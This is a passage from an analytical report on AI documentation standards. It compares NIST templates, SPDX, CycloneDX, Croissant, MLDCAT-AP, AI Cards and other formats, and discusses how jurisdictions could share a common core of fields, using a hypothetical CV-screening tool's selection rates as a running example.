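NIST originally considered also covering systems. Its *Extended Outline* (2025), which preceded the draft, acknowledged substantial interest in the idea but dropped it. A system template would have to deal with architectural choices, interactions between models, and systems with very different goals, and researchers and companies had less experience documenting these. NIST called system documentation a natural extension for later. Amironesei and Dunietz kept this decision in 2026, adding that they had found no principled way to include some components around a model, such as a filter on its answers, while excluding others.

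The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil society group in Washington, objected to the outline. According to CADE's summary of its comments, *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of AI's most significant risks come from how components interact. CDT said it had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and it wanted NIST to acknowledge the importance of system documentation and make it a focus of future work.

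CDT also asked for practical advice on what to document first, how to fit the templates to an organisation's size and how often to update records. The draft now covers some of CDT's smaller requests. For example, the annex has a subfield for the training stage at which developers used each dataset, and it covers robustness to both attacks and changed conditions. But the draft gives no interval for updates.

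CDT probably had in mind the review by Winecoff and Bogen, who both work there. They classed eight of the 37 frameworks, including FactSheets, as mainly about systems. For seven of the eight, someone had filled in the form for a real or hypothetical system to show that it was possible. The eighth had no evaluation. None of the eight papers reported a study with practitioners, whereas seven of the 21 frameworks for datasets and models came with one. CDT was therefore right that system frameworks exist, but they are less mature, as NIST said.

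Immaturity is a good reason not to make fields compulsory, because a standard could lock in the wrong ones, but it is a weaker reason to have no template, given how little NIST's other templates require. A system template could require only the system's identity and offer optional fields for its components, settings, human oversight and tests of the whole system. This would commit companies to very little, and readers would know where to look for the CV screener's selection rates. The EU will in any case require providers of new high-risk systems to document most of these things under Annex IV.

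### The three TechOps cases

Lucaj and colleagues wrote a system template, which they call application documentation. It covers how the components fit together, where the system runs, what could go wrong, who can override the system and how the company handles incidents. They matched this template and their data and model templates to the AI Act's requirements.

Eight of the people Lucaj and colleagues interviewed were worried about duplicating information across the three templates, so the team used colour to mark the parts of the application template that authors should take from the data and model records. The data and model templates also have a section on known uses, where companies that build on a dataset or model can add theirs. If the licensed model's maker used TechOps, the CV screener's provider could list its product there, and the maker would know whom to warn about a fault.

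They tried each template on one case. For the data template, they documented skin-tone labels that people had assigned to customers' photographs at an online retailer. The retailer was developing software that estimated body measurements from photographs to recommend clothing sizes, and it used the labels to check whether the software worked less well for some customers. The record shows that most of the customers had light skin. A developer who wants to reuse the data can see from this that a system might perform worse for people with darker skin, and that the data include few examples for testing this.

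For the model template, Lucaj and colleagues documented ALiSNet, a neural network in the same software that extracts a customer's silhouette from front and side phone photographs. It performed well regardless of gender and skin tone, but its accuracy showed statistically significant differences between body shapes. Even for the body shapes with the worst results, the average error was smaller than a trained person's typical measuring error. They still recommend testing the whole system on different body shapes, because later components can magnify small errors. This supports CDT's argument that a good model record can show a developer where to look for unfair size recommendations, but only a test of the whole system can find them.

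The third case is less convincing. In their paper, Lucaj and colleagues present a construction-safety system, which uses cameras and sensors to detect dangers such as missing protective equipment, as a real-world test of the application template. But in the published record, TechOps' *SafeSiteAI Application Documentation*, they label the system as fictional and list its owner as George Costanza of Vandelay Industries, both names from the sitcom *Seinfeld*.

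Even so, the invented record suggests what system documentation can add. It prohibits using the cameras to score workers' productivity, requires a person to validate alerts, and warns that accuracy falls in poor light and bad weather. Most of this would not belong in a record of a single model.

The accuracy entry is much less helpful. It gives no figures and only refers readers to the latest scores in a model registry. Readers without access to the registry can't see the scores, which change each time the company updates its models, even though Lucaj and colleagues themselves recommend treating each version of a record as a fixed snapshot. The system also uses ALiSNet to pick out construction workers and their equipment in video. ALiSNet was built for customers' phone photographs, and the record has no results for this new use. These gaps matter even in a fictional example because companies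 are likely to copy it.

The first two cases are decent evidence that the data and model templates can hold useful findings about real products. For the system template, Lucaj and colleagues have shown only that someone can fill it in, and the evidence for most of the older frameworks is equally limited. In their interviews, they collected opinions about the templates but did not test whether readers could use a finished record to find a fault.

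Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has also published guidance on system records. Its *Technical documentation guideline* (2025) divides the documentation for a high-risk system into twelve parts based on Annex IV. One of its two running examples, a system for employee promotions, is much closer to CV screening than a construction site is. The guide is not binding and covers only EU law, and its December 2025 version predates the Omnibus. The CV screener's provider could still use the guide's outline for the system record and NIST's fields for the test data.

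## Choosing a machine-readable format

The CV screener's provider has to choose an interchange format, meaning a schema and file syntax that both sides use, to exchange its finished entries with customers and regulators. Several exist, each originally developed for a narrower purpose. Software engineers created SPDX and CycloneDX to list the components of a program. Croissant and MLDCAT-AP describe datasets and models so that people can find and reuse them. AI Cards, Compliance Cards and the AI risk manifest are researchers' proposals for dealing with regulation.

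### Plain JSON and linked data

The meaning of a label in a plain JSON file, such as "selected", is written down only in the format's specification, if anywhere. When two companies use the label differently, software that combines their files will add up numbers that measure different things.

Linked data puts more of the meaning into the file, in four steps:

1. The author breaks the record into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "CV screener 2.1 – has deployer – employer".
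2. The author replaces the names with web addresses, each of which stands for one thing. The EU's "deployer" (the employer) and California's (the developer) get different addresses, so software can't mix them up.
3. Whoever maintains the vocabulary publishes a definition at each address and states how the terms relate, for example that screening applicants is a kind of recruitment. Such a set of defined and related terms is an ontology.
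4. Software merges statements from different files. If the licensed model's maker and the screener's provider use the same address for the model, a program can join their records without anyone matching the names by hand.

Developers can write linked data as JSON too. A JSON-LD file is ordinary JSON with an added section, called the context, that gives the web address for each label. A program that doesn't need the addresses can ignore them.

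The extra work of using linked data is worthwhile mainly when many organisations' records have to fit together. A regulator could search thousands of records for hiring systems that have no measure against discrimination, even if their providers had used different software. For a single supplier and customer, plain JSON is usually easier. Most programmers know it, and a schema can reject a file that lacks a compulsory field. In linked data, a missing statement isn't an error by default, because another file might contain it, so someone has to write separate rules about what a complete record needs. Someone also has to keep the web addresses working for as long as people use the records. Even then, two companies can pick different addresses for the same idea.

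A draft of the next ISO standard for SPDX describes the SPDX form of JSON as "a strict subset of JSON-LD". Its layout is fixed, so ordinary tools can check it, and linked-data tools can also read it. The SPDX AI Working Group shows one sample record in both JSON and Turtle, a compact notation for linked data. Converting between these two loses nothing because both contain the same statements, but converting between formats with different fields can lose information.

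### SPDX and CycloneDX

Manufacturers have long used bills of materials, which list a product's parts. A software company with a good one can quickly find out whether a newly discovered security flaw affects its products. SPDX and CycloneDX are machine-readable formats for these lists. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, and ISO adopted an earlier version in 2021. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) is the second edition of the formal standard based on it. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025), companies tend to prefer SPDX for tracking licences and origins and CycloneDX for managing security flaws.

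Rajbahadur and colleagues, several of whom helped with the work, describe how an open working group extended SPDX to AI. The group considered 103 candidate fields, comparing its list with model cards, datasheets and FactSheets. It kept the fields that members agreed were necessary and knew how to represent. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has one profile for AI and one for datasets. The paper reports 36 new fields, although its breakdown (20 for AI and 18 for datasets) adds up to 38. Only 11 are compulsory, because the group cared more about adoption than completeness.

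Rajbahadur and colleagues compared SPDX with the information that the EU requires when a provider registers a high-risk system or its real-world tests. SPDX could record 13 of the 14 items, all except who took part in the testing. At a large multinational software company, a team found that SPDX fields could fill in all of the company's internal ethics and legal checklists, but only 60% of the fields in its existing model cards. For models from other companies, software could fill in 40% of the fields automatically from sources such as Hugging Face.

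These figures measure only whether a format has somewhere to put a fact. A free-text field can hold almost anything, and Rajbahadur and colleagues acknowledge that SPDX's good match with medical-device rules depends partly on general fields for comments and summaries. nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a reference page on the format, lists a model's limitations and training information as plain text, and test results as pairs of a name and a value with no further structure. The two conformance rules for the AI profile, set out in SPDX's specification page *AI*, require a record to give the licence that the package's maker declared and the one that the record's author concluded applies. A record of the CV screener could satisfy both rules without any test results.

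CycloneDX is better for recording test results. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains how to write a model card in CycloneDX 1.7. The card has fields for intended users, uses, limitations and energy consumption, and for fairness assessments that name a group at risk, the possible harm and a remedy. A performance metric can have a type, a value, a confidence interval and a "slice", the part of the test data that the value refers to. Slices let a provider give separate results for men and women, which Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to include.

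The guide also contains an error that a schema won't catch. It records a score of 58.2 for the model Qwen-7B on a test of general knowledge, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72, but a score has to lie inside its own interval. Someone seems to have centred the interval on the 95% confidence level instead of the score; with around 14,000 questions, the right interval would be roughly 57.4 to 59.0. The file is still valid because the example stores all three numbers as text and nothing compares them. A provider that uses CycloneDX should add its own rule to check that each score lies inside its interval.

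Both formats lack dedicated fields for some security information. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) checked SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 against a list of evidence a buyer might want about a language model. SPDX covered identity, licences and summaries of test results fairly well, while CycloneDX covered little beyond identity. Neither had dedicated fields for the safety of loading the model's files, changes such as compression or add-on parameters, or the results of security probes on the running model. OWASP's newer guide, however, shows how to record compressed versions and the component that splits text into pieces for the model, partly with general-purpose name-value entries.

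SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate for version 3.1 in January and warned that features might still change. Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026) lists new profiles for hardware, services, safety, supply chains and operations, and an increase from 59 to 76 in the types of relation between components. OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. A 2.0 file would record who made each finding and the evidence for it, so it could include conflicting findings from a supplier and an auditor.

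OWASP counts more than 300 tools that support CycloneDX, but that count covers all software, and far fewer companies write bills of materials for AI than for ordinary software. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this to low awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping the lists current. In a survey it cites, only about half the respondents were familiar with even ordinary software bills of materials. It also warns that two partly incompatible standards confuse developers.

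### Croissant and MLDCAT-AP

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities best known for its AI benchmarks, released Croissant, a JSON-LD format for describing datasets, in 2024. A Croissant file gives the dataset's licence and origin, lists its files and describes their structure, for instance that one column contains the text of a CV and another the applicant's sex. Common machine learning tools can then load the data without custom code, so developers have a reason to want the file apart from regulation. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three sites that host datasets, all support it. The CV screener's provider could use Croissant to document its 350 test CVs while keeping the data private. It would need something else for the model and the selection rates. Rajbahadur and colleagues also object that formats like Croissant separate the AI components from the rest of the software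 they run in.

MLDCAT-AP covers models as well as datasets. It extends DCAT-AP, the shared vocabulary that European public data portals already use to describe their contents, to machine learning. SEMIC, a European Commission programme for making public bodies' data compatible, developed it with OpenML. According to Interoperable Europe's *MLDCAT-AP*, the first version appeared in January 2023. Additions from the AI Act's annexes on general-purpose models followed in February 2025, and version 3.0.0 added elements from the EU's code of practice that September. Interoperable Europe lists version 3.1.0 with a release date of 3 June 2026.

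SEMIC's *MLDCAT-AP* (2026), a candidate version from May, matches many of its fields to provisions of the Act or the code. This is useful for the maker of the CV screener's underlying model, who has to document the same facts for the AI Office. The vocabulary also has separate entries for a risk's probability, severity and mitigation. But a model's intended use, biases and evaluation results are free text, so software would have to extract a result like "21 of 150 women" from a sentence.

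The bigger problem for the screener is that MLDCAT-AP has an entry for models but none for whole systems. SEMIC defines a machine learning model as a file and requires every model to have at least one file with a download address. These rules suit a catalogue of open models, but they are awkward for a model that a company offers only as a paid online service, and more so for a whole product built on such a model.

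MLDCAT-AP has had one published pilot since the work with OpenML, and it was with AI4EOSC, a European project that ended in August 2025. AI4EOSC built a platform where scientists can develop, share and run models. The platform already described each model in its own format. The pilot team used a JSON-LD context to map this format to MLDCAT-AP, and the platform can now supply each description in either format. The conversion is automatic, and the scientists didn't have to change how they work.

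Publishing linked data this way takes about as little work as possible, and other platforms could copy the approach. But Interoperable Europe gives no figures on how much of the information carried over or on its use by anyone else's software. A context can only map one label to another with the same meaning, so it can't supply a fact the platform never collected or split a paragraph into separate fields.

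### AI Cards, AIRO and VAIR

*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposes a format centred on the system and its use, which the catalogue formats neglect. An AI Card has nine sections: general information, intended use, key components, data processing, human involvement, risk profile, quality, planned changes, and regulations and certification. It links to the records of the system's models and datasets instead of repeating them. Each card has a visual version for people and a linked-data version for software. The visual version is deliberately brief, partly so that a provider can share it without revealing confidential details.

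The linked-data version takes most of its terms from AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology. AIRO provides the general concepts and their relations, while a companion vocabulary, VAIR, lists specific kinds of each concept (Golpayegani, 2025, *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*). In an AI Card, the intended use has five parts: the domain, the purpose, the AI capability, the deployer and the people subject to the output. For the CV screener, these might be employment, screening of applicants, text analysis, employers and job applicants. Software can check such an entry against a set of rules and flag the system as possibly high-risk under the AI Act, without having to interpret prose.

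Harshvardhan Pandit, who worked on both AI Cards and AIRO, criticised MLDCAT-AP for storing the intended purpose as text. He made the criticism in an April 2026 public review of *AIDOC-AP* (by Neumaier, Dam and Kovac), a newer format for Annex IV documentation that does the same. He pointed out that nobody can state how two purposes are related if they are just text, whereas defined concepts can be broader or narrower than one another. A program could then identify screening CVs and ranking candidates as kinds of recruitment. It could also flag a changed purpose, which matters because many duties under the Act depend on the purpose.

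Neumaier accepted the criticism but replied that text was a pragmatic choice, because providers now write their documentation that way. Both have a point. A provider can already describe its product in a sentence, but choosing the right concept from a vocabulary takes training, and a bad choice would look more precise than it is. A format could ask for both a sentence and a concept from the vocabulary.

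Golpayegani and colleagues tried out AI Cards by filling one in for Proctify, an illustrative system that watches students through their webcams during online exams. The system analyses head position, gaze direction and points on the face. A second model, which the provider trained itself, decides whether the behaviour looks suspicious, and if it does, an alarm alerts a human instructor. The card lists several risks. The system may be less accurate for students with darker skin and raise more false alarms for those who wear glasses. It both raises more false alarms and misses more suspicious behaviour when a disability or health problem affects a student's facial behaviour. Instructors may also trust the alarms too much. The countermeasures include more representative data, frequent accuracy tests, expert supervisors and clear procedures for responding to an alarm.

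The visual card summarises these risks, and the linked-data file can connect each one to its causes, consequences and countermeasures. A university choosing between such products could search for those with a known problem affecting disabled students. The example shows that AIRO can express this kind of record, but Golpayegani and colleagues didn't test whether anyone else's software can use it, and the example includes no error rates.

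In a survey of 23 students of data protection and AI law in Dublin, taken after a presentation on the cards, the students generally thought the machine-readable version would be useful for automated tools and for the EU's register. Four saw no value in the cards for communicating with the public. The cards scored 66.3 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, slightly below the usual average of about 68, and the students leaned towards thinking that users would need technical help. The survey is weak evidence for or against the cards because the students had seen them presented but had not worked with them.

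AIRO and VAIR have better prospects than the cards themselves. Pandit says that they are now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a broader set of legal terms that he and others have maintained for eight years, and that MLDCAT-AP uses some of its terms. The *AI Catalogue Application Profile* combines AIRO with the vocabulary used by Europe's data portals to describe whole AI systems in a catalogue.

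### Compliance Cards and the risk manifest

*Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for a program to check compliance while developers are still trying out different models and datasets. Projects, datasets and models each have their own kind of card, filled in by whoever knows that component best. The templates are in YAML, a text format similar to JSON, so that developers can add them to the metadata of model cards on Hugging Face. Answers must be in a fixed format, such as true or false or a whole number. The program then applies if-then rules based on the AI Act to predict whether the project as a whole complies.

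A developer of the CV screener could run this check each time it considered a different underlying model. Restricting the answers makes the check possible but removes most of what a reader would want to know. An answer of "true" can record that someone tested for bias, but not that the tool selected 21 of 150 women. The rules also encode one interpretation of one law, so someone would have to review them again after the Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026.

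The AI risk manifest is the only one of these formats designed for several jurisdictions. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compares it to a nutrition label. The manifest must cover at least bias, energy use and the origin of the data, and must include a fairness metric. A separate table matches groups of fields to duties like those in the EU AI Act and to the parts of NIST's risk management framework. In the slides by Wasi and colleagues, the risk class is labelled with its jurisdiction, so a manifest could list the same product as high-risk in the EU and in a different class elsewhere.

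Their short sample, for a system that helps prioritise patients, gives a "disparate impact ratio" of 0.87. This is the same kind of measure as New York's impact ratio, but the sample doesn't specify which groups it compares or how many patients the test included. The equivalent entry for the CV screener would be 0.70, which an employer in New York couldn't use without asking the provider what it referred to. The table of legal duties is also general. It links the fairness fields to "bias monitoring", which helps someone find the right part of a record but doesn't provide the figures a particular law requires. Wasi and colleagues present a fuller version in an appendix, but the manifest remains a proposal.

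### Five facts in two formats

CycloneDX and SPDX are the most established of the formats that can describe something like the CV screener, so a provider may well have customers who use each. The extracts below record the same five facts: the product's name and version, its purpose, the model it contains, the selection rate for men and the selection rate for women. They leave out the file headers and some compulsory entries. In CycloneDX 1.7:

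```
"type": "machine-learning-model",
"name": "CV screener",
"version": "2.1",
"components": [
  { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "[licensed model]" }
],
"modelCard": {
  "considerations": {
    "useCases": [ "Suggests which applicants a recruiter should consider" ]
  },
  "quantitativeAnalysis": {
    "performanceMetrics": [
      { "type": "selection rate", "slice": "men", "value": "0.20",
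        "confidenceInterval": { "lowerBound": "0.145", "upperBound": "0.255" } },
      { "type": "selection rate", "slice": "women", "value": "0.14",
        "confidenceInterval": { "lowerBound": "0.084", "upperBound": "0.196" } }
    ]
  }
}
```

CycloneDX reserves its model card for components declared as models, so the provider has to call the whole screener a model in order to include the selection rates. In SPDX 3.0:

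```
{ "type": "ai_AIPackage",
  "spdxId": "urn:example:cv-screener-2.1",
  "name": "CV screener",
  "software_packageVersion": "2.1",
  "ai_informationAboutApplication":
    "Suggests which applicants a recruiter should consider",
  "ai_metric": [
    { "type": "DictionaryEntry", "key": "selection rate, men", "value": "0.20" },
    { "type": "DictionaryEntry", "key": "selection rate, women", "value": "0.14" }
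  ] },
{ "type": "Relationship",
  "from": "urn:example:cv-screener-2.1",
  "relationshipType": "contains",
  "to": [ "urn:example:licensed-model" ] }
```

Software that converts the first record into the second preserves the name, the version and the link to the licensed model. It also keeps the purpose as a sentence, but in a field that can hold other information about how people use the model, so a program can no longer reliably identify which sentence states the purpose.

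Test results lose more in the conversion. SPDX has no field for a slice, so the converter has to add "women" to the metric's name. Another converter might write "female selection rate", and a program searching for women's results would have no reliable way to match the two names. SPDX has no field for the confidence interval either, so readers lose their only clue to the size of the test. A statistician could use the intervals in the CycloneDX file to estimate that the test covered about 200 men and 150 women, but 0.20 without an interval could equally mean one man out of five.

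Converting the file back makes the problem worse, because the result has a metric called "selection rate, women" and no slice. Under OWASP's guide, a missing slice indicates that the figure covers the full set of test data. A program that follows the guide would therefore read 14% as the rate for all 350 applicants, when the overall rate was about 17%. Neither conversion would produce an error message, because both files are valid.

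Converting from SPDX to CycloneDX also loses information. SPDX has a field for the threshold at which a score becomes a decision, where the provider could record the screener's yes-or-no rule. A CycloneDX metric has no such field, so the converter would have to put the threshold in a general name-value entry that other companies' software may not recognise.

Two organisations can reduce these losses by agreeing on names for the extra values and sending the original file with the converted one. HL7 Austria's *Model Card Reference* (2026), part of a draft format for health records, avoids conversion by storing only a link to the model card. This loses no information, but software can process the card's contents only if the linked document is machine-readable.

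### Matching the format to the job

The result for women shows how much the formats differ in what they can hold.

| Format | Maintainer or origin | What it describes | Where the result for women goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0 | Linux Foundation | Software, models, datasets | A rate, with "women" in its name |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | OWASP, Ecma | Software, models, datasets | A rate, with a group and a confidence interval |
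| Croissant | MLCommons | Datasets | Nowhere; it describes only the test CVs |
| MLDCAT-AP | European Commission | Models and datasets in a catalogue | Free text |
| AI Cards | Researchers in Dublin and at the Commission | One use of a system, with its risks | Summary scores on the card, more detail in linked data |
| Compliance Cards | Researchers led from Cambridge | Facts that affect compliance with the AI Act | An answer from a fixed set, such as "true" |
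| Risk manifest | Wasi and colleagues | A system's bias, energy use and data | A ratio of 0.70 |

A provider can calculate a rate from the counts, a ratio from the rates, and a yes or no from the ratio, but it can't reverse these steps. A ratio of 0.70 might come from rates of 14% and 20% or from 35% and 50%. So the CV screener's provider should keep its own master record with the counts, the definition of "selected" and the date of the test, and generate the other formats from it. The master record can be plain JSON or a database, as long as every entry has a written definition.

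CycloneDX is the best choice for business customers who want test results broken down by group, and SPDX for those mainly concerned with licences and the origin of components. None of the laws that apply to the screener names either format, so the choice may depend on the customer's existing software. The provider should state the exact format version in each file and avoid relying on SPDX 3.1 or CycloneDX 2.0 features until its customers' tools support them.

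Croissant is the obvious format for a dataset that others will load and use. MLDCAT-AP suits public bodies and research platforms that want to catalogue models, especially if they already use DCAT-AP for their data. An authority that wants to compare the purposes and risks of whole systems needs something closer to AI Cards. It would do better to use the AIRO terms from the Data Privacy Vocabulary than to invent its own. NIST's OSCAL, a format for security assessments, is worth considering for audit evidence.

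Compliance Cards can serve as an early warning during development, provided that nobody treats the prediction as proof of compliance. The risk manifest is too new to build a product on, but its practice of labelling a risk class with the jurisdiction is useful, and a provider can add such a label to its master record now.

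## Fitting local rules to a common core

The CV screener's provider can now store its facts once and export them in several formats, but the EU, New York City and South Korea still require different things of it. If every jurisdiction using a standard shared a set of fields, called a common core, the provider could fill in those fields once and then add what each place requires. Buckley and colleagues first posted a plan for this in 2023 and revised it in January 2026. They claim it would let potentially conflicting local regulations coexist.

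### A shared foundation and local offices

The plan would give the technical work to a new Global AI Technical Foundation, which would set no policy. The foundation would maintain a shared data model that defines what a record can describe (companies, their AI products and where those products are in use) and how these things relate. It would also oversee identifiers, which are codes that each refer to exactly one organisation or system. Local bodies would issue the codes, as they do for company identifiers in finance. The jurisdictions' own AI offices would fund and govern the foundation.

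Each AI office would decide which systems its rules cover, which fields are compulsory, what to add to the shared model and how much the public may see. It would also keep a register and publish a catalogue of standardised measures, which are tests defined closely enough, including the data to use, for people to compare the results of different systems. The right measures depend on the product. A hiring tool might need selection rates for each group, while buyers of a self-driving car might want to know how far it drives without a crash in the conditions human drivers face. Buckley and colleagues encourage offices to choose the same measures but leave the decision to each office.

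For the CV screener, the process might go like this:

1. The provider registers with the EU's office, which issues identifiers for the company and the screener, and enters the shared facts.
2. The EU's office, or an auditor or automated test that it approves, measures how the screener performs and stores the results in the EU's register.
3. The provider registers in New York under the same identifiers. The office there copies the shared facts from the EU's register and asks only for what is missing.
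4. New York adds the results of its own measures to its register.

Buckley and colleagues expect the greatest benefit to come from comparing products. In their example from US employment law, a plaintiff alleging discrimination can point to a gap in outcomes between groups. The employer can reply that the practice meets a business need, and the plaintiff can then propose an alternative that meets the same need with a smaller gap. Plaintiffs usually fail at this last step because they know nothing about the alternatives. A public register showing three hiring tools with similar accuracy, one of them with a much larger gap, would supply the missing evidence. Buckley and colleagues conclude that using the tool with the larger gap would then be illegal. That is too confident, because a court could decide that similar accuracy isn't all an employer needs.

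Much of what the plan requires doesn't exist yet. Buckley and colleagues compared laws and proposals in seven jurisdictions and found no existing or planned AI office or register in New York City or South Korea, two of the screener's three markets. Among the laws in force, only New York's had standardised measures (impact ratios).

### What a profile may change

The plan leaves open how far an office may go in altering the shared model. Amironesei and Dunietz have a rule for this in their NIST draft, where anyone may publish a profile for a sector, a type of model, a level of risk or a place with its own legal requirements. A profile may:

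- make an optional field recommended or compulsory, either always or under stated conditions
- add fields and subfields
- specify how to fill in a field, for example by fixing a date format
- specify when authors should or must leave information out

A local profile may not contradict or relax the core, so a field that is compulsory in the core stays compulsory everywhere. Any record that conforms to a profile therefore conforms to the core, and software written for the core can read the shared part of every record, even if its developers don't know about the profile.

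The NIST templates don't cover whole systems, but the same rule would work for a record of the CV screener. In this simplified, invented version, each jurisdiction has its own block:

```
"core": {
  "product": "CV screener",
  "version": "2.1",
  "selection_test": {
    "selected_means": "[definition]",
    "men":   { "tested": 200, "selected": 40 },
    "women": { "tested": 150, "selected": 21 }
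  }
},
"eu":          { "accuracy_by_group": "[figures]" },
"new_york":    { "auditor": "[name]", "audit_date": "[date]" },
"south_korea": { "high_impact": "[yes or no]" }
```

The rule keeps each profile compatible with the core, but two profiles that follow it can still conflict with each other. If one required results by ethnicity and another required authors to leave them out, no single record could conform to both. Two profiles could also each add a field called "deployer" but use it for different companies. Separate blocks like those above prevent this mix-up, as do the web addresses that linked data uses to identify terms.

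### Extra fields

Profiles handle extra fields well. The provider still has to collect the extra information, but it enters each shared fact only once.

Some evidence suggests that one record can serve several laws. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool that checks a single model card against five policies: the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, California's privacy law, Colorado's AI law and Canada's abandoned AI bill. Many commercial tools make users fill in a separate questionnaire for each policy.

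The card has 23 sections, including intended uses, bias mitigation, performance for different groups and human oversight. Authors fill them in with ordinary text. The tool splits every policy into articles and paragraphs with uniform labels. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then rates how relevant each section of the card is to each article, from 0 to 5, so that the tool can skip irrelevant pairs, such as contact details and an article on risk assessment. The model rates the remaining pairs from 0 (fully compliant) to 5 (a critical violation) and explains each score. The user gets a coloured grid of the problems and a list of suggested fixes.

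The first step cut the number of pairs from 4,907 to 2,204, a 55% reduction. Yang and colleagues report a 44.9% reduction, but that is the share that remained. A check against all five policies took under two minutes and cost about $3. Adding a policy as long as the AI Act cost $4.44, not counting an optional human review of 15 to 20 minutes.

To test the scores, Yang and colleagues hired three lawyers to rate 324 pairs drawn from three model cards and two of the five policies. The tool's violation scores were within one point of the lawyers' median 94% of the time, and the rank correlation was 0.63. The 94% figure overstates the tool's accuracy, because the lawyers found little or nothing wrong in most pairs, so a program that always answered 0 would probably have done well too. The tool also tended to underrate serious violations, which providers most need to know about. Newer language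 models would probably do better, but the lawyers agreed with one another only moderately, so it isn't clear what a perfect score would be.

Yang and colleagues also had 12 AI practitioners fill in a card for a system of their own, which took 28 minutes on average. Seven had described themselves as fairly familiar with AI policy, but five of those seven learned from the tool that they had overlooked major obligations. One participant concluded that a small team might launch in California or Canada before the EU. Another admitted that they might respond to a warning by deleting the offending sentence from the card.

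PASTA shows that half an hour of writing can support a rough check against several policies, even without a formal core, because the language model matches the text to the relevant articles. But the tool assesses each policy separately, and Yang and colleagues leave detecting conflicts between policies to future work, so PASTA doesn't test the harder part of Buckley and colleagues' claim.

### Conflicting definitions

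Suppose three jurisdictions forbid hiring tools with "excessive disparity" between men and women but define it differently. The first uses the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which the lower selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. The second, invented for this example, allows the rates to differ by no more than 0.10. The third, also invented, forbids a tool only if the gap is statistically significant. The CV screener selected 40 of 200 men, a rate of 0.20, and 21 of 150 women, a rate of 0.14.

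| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of at least 0.80 | 0.14 ÷ 0.20 = 0.70 | Fails |
| Difference of at most 0.10 | 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06 | Passes |
| No gap significant at the 5% level | About a 14% chance of a gap this large if the true rates are equal | Passes |

Which of the first two rules is stricter depends on the higher selection rate. The four-fifths rule allows a gap of up to a fifth of that rate, while the other rule allows a gap of up to 0.10. The two limits are equal when the higher rate is 50%. Below that the four-fifths rule is stricter, and above it the fixed limit is. If the provider loosened the screener's yes-or-no rule so that it selected 140 of 200 men (70%) and 87 of 150 women (58%), the ratio would be 0.83 and the difference 0.12. The screener would then pass the four-fifths rule, which it had failed, but exceed the 0.10 limit, which it had met.

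A shared field containing only "pass" or "fail" would therefore be useless across borders. A field containing only the ratio would be little better, because a ratio of 0.70 can go with an acceptable difference of 0.06 or an unacceptable one of 0.15. The third rule also requires the counts behind the two rates. If the screener had selected 400 of 2,000 men and 210 of 1,500 women, the rates would be unchanged, but the gap between them would be highly statistically significant. So the core has to include the counts, and each profile can add its own calculation and verdict.

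The same approach resolves many other differences in definition. The record of the underlying model can give the number of calculations used in training, and the EU and California can each apply their own threshold. The core can have separate fields for the organisation that uses the system and the one that makes it available, and each profile can state which of them is the "deployer" under its law. The core can also describe what an update changed and give the test results before and after, leaving each jurisdiction to decide whether the change was substantial.

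Counts can't resolve every difference, though. If one law counts an applicant as selected after an interview and another as soon as a recruiter takes a second look, the provider needs figures for both stages. Selection counts are also not enough to calculate accuracy. Ethnicity categories differ between countries, and converting totals for New York's seven categories into another country's categories requires going back to the individual applicants. In these cases the provider has to collect more data or run another test. The standard can only ensure that the results are labelled clearly enough to keep people from comparing them by mistake.

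Governments may also disagree about whether such gaps should matter at all. Buckley and colleagues point to a US executive order of April 2025 that seeks to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts", so that employers would no longer be liable for unequal outcomes alone. They suggest that registers could also show how strongly each piece of information about an applicant influences the result. In their example, one tool relies directly on race and another on postcodes, which can stand in for race. Influence scores need a separate test, but an office that rejects selection rates could require them without changing the core.

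### Contradictory commands

Giving each authority its own version of a record resolves some contradictions between local rules. If New York requires results by ethnicity and another jurisdiction forbids them, the provider can fill in the field for New York and omit it from the other version. The NIST rule allows this because a profile may require authors to omit information. The version without the results should show that something is missing and which law is responsible. Otherwise, a reader might think the provider never ran the test.

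A format can't resolve contradictory orders from two governments, as when an EU authority demands training data that China refuses to release. The record can list the data as "withheld", with the name of the law and the date of the refusal. The EU authority would then know why it hadn't received the data, but the provider would still be breaking EU law. Only the governments can resolve the conflict, by changing one of the laws or negotiating an exception.

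Buckley and colleagues' claim is true in a narrower sense than the word "conflicting" suggests. The differences they discuss are mostly in which measures an office requires, how much it publishes and how quickly it acts. Their framework could accommodate all of these differences, which are far more common than direct contradictions.

### The price of a small core

A core that requires very little is the easiest for many governments to accept, but records that conform to it may have little in common. Two records that conform to the NIST templates, for example, may share only identifying details.

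Optional fields are less useful for comparing products than they look, because both providers must fill in the field. If half of providers report selection counts, independently of one another, people can compare only a quarter of product pairs. In practice the results would also be biased, because providers with poor figures have the most reason to leave the field empty.

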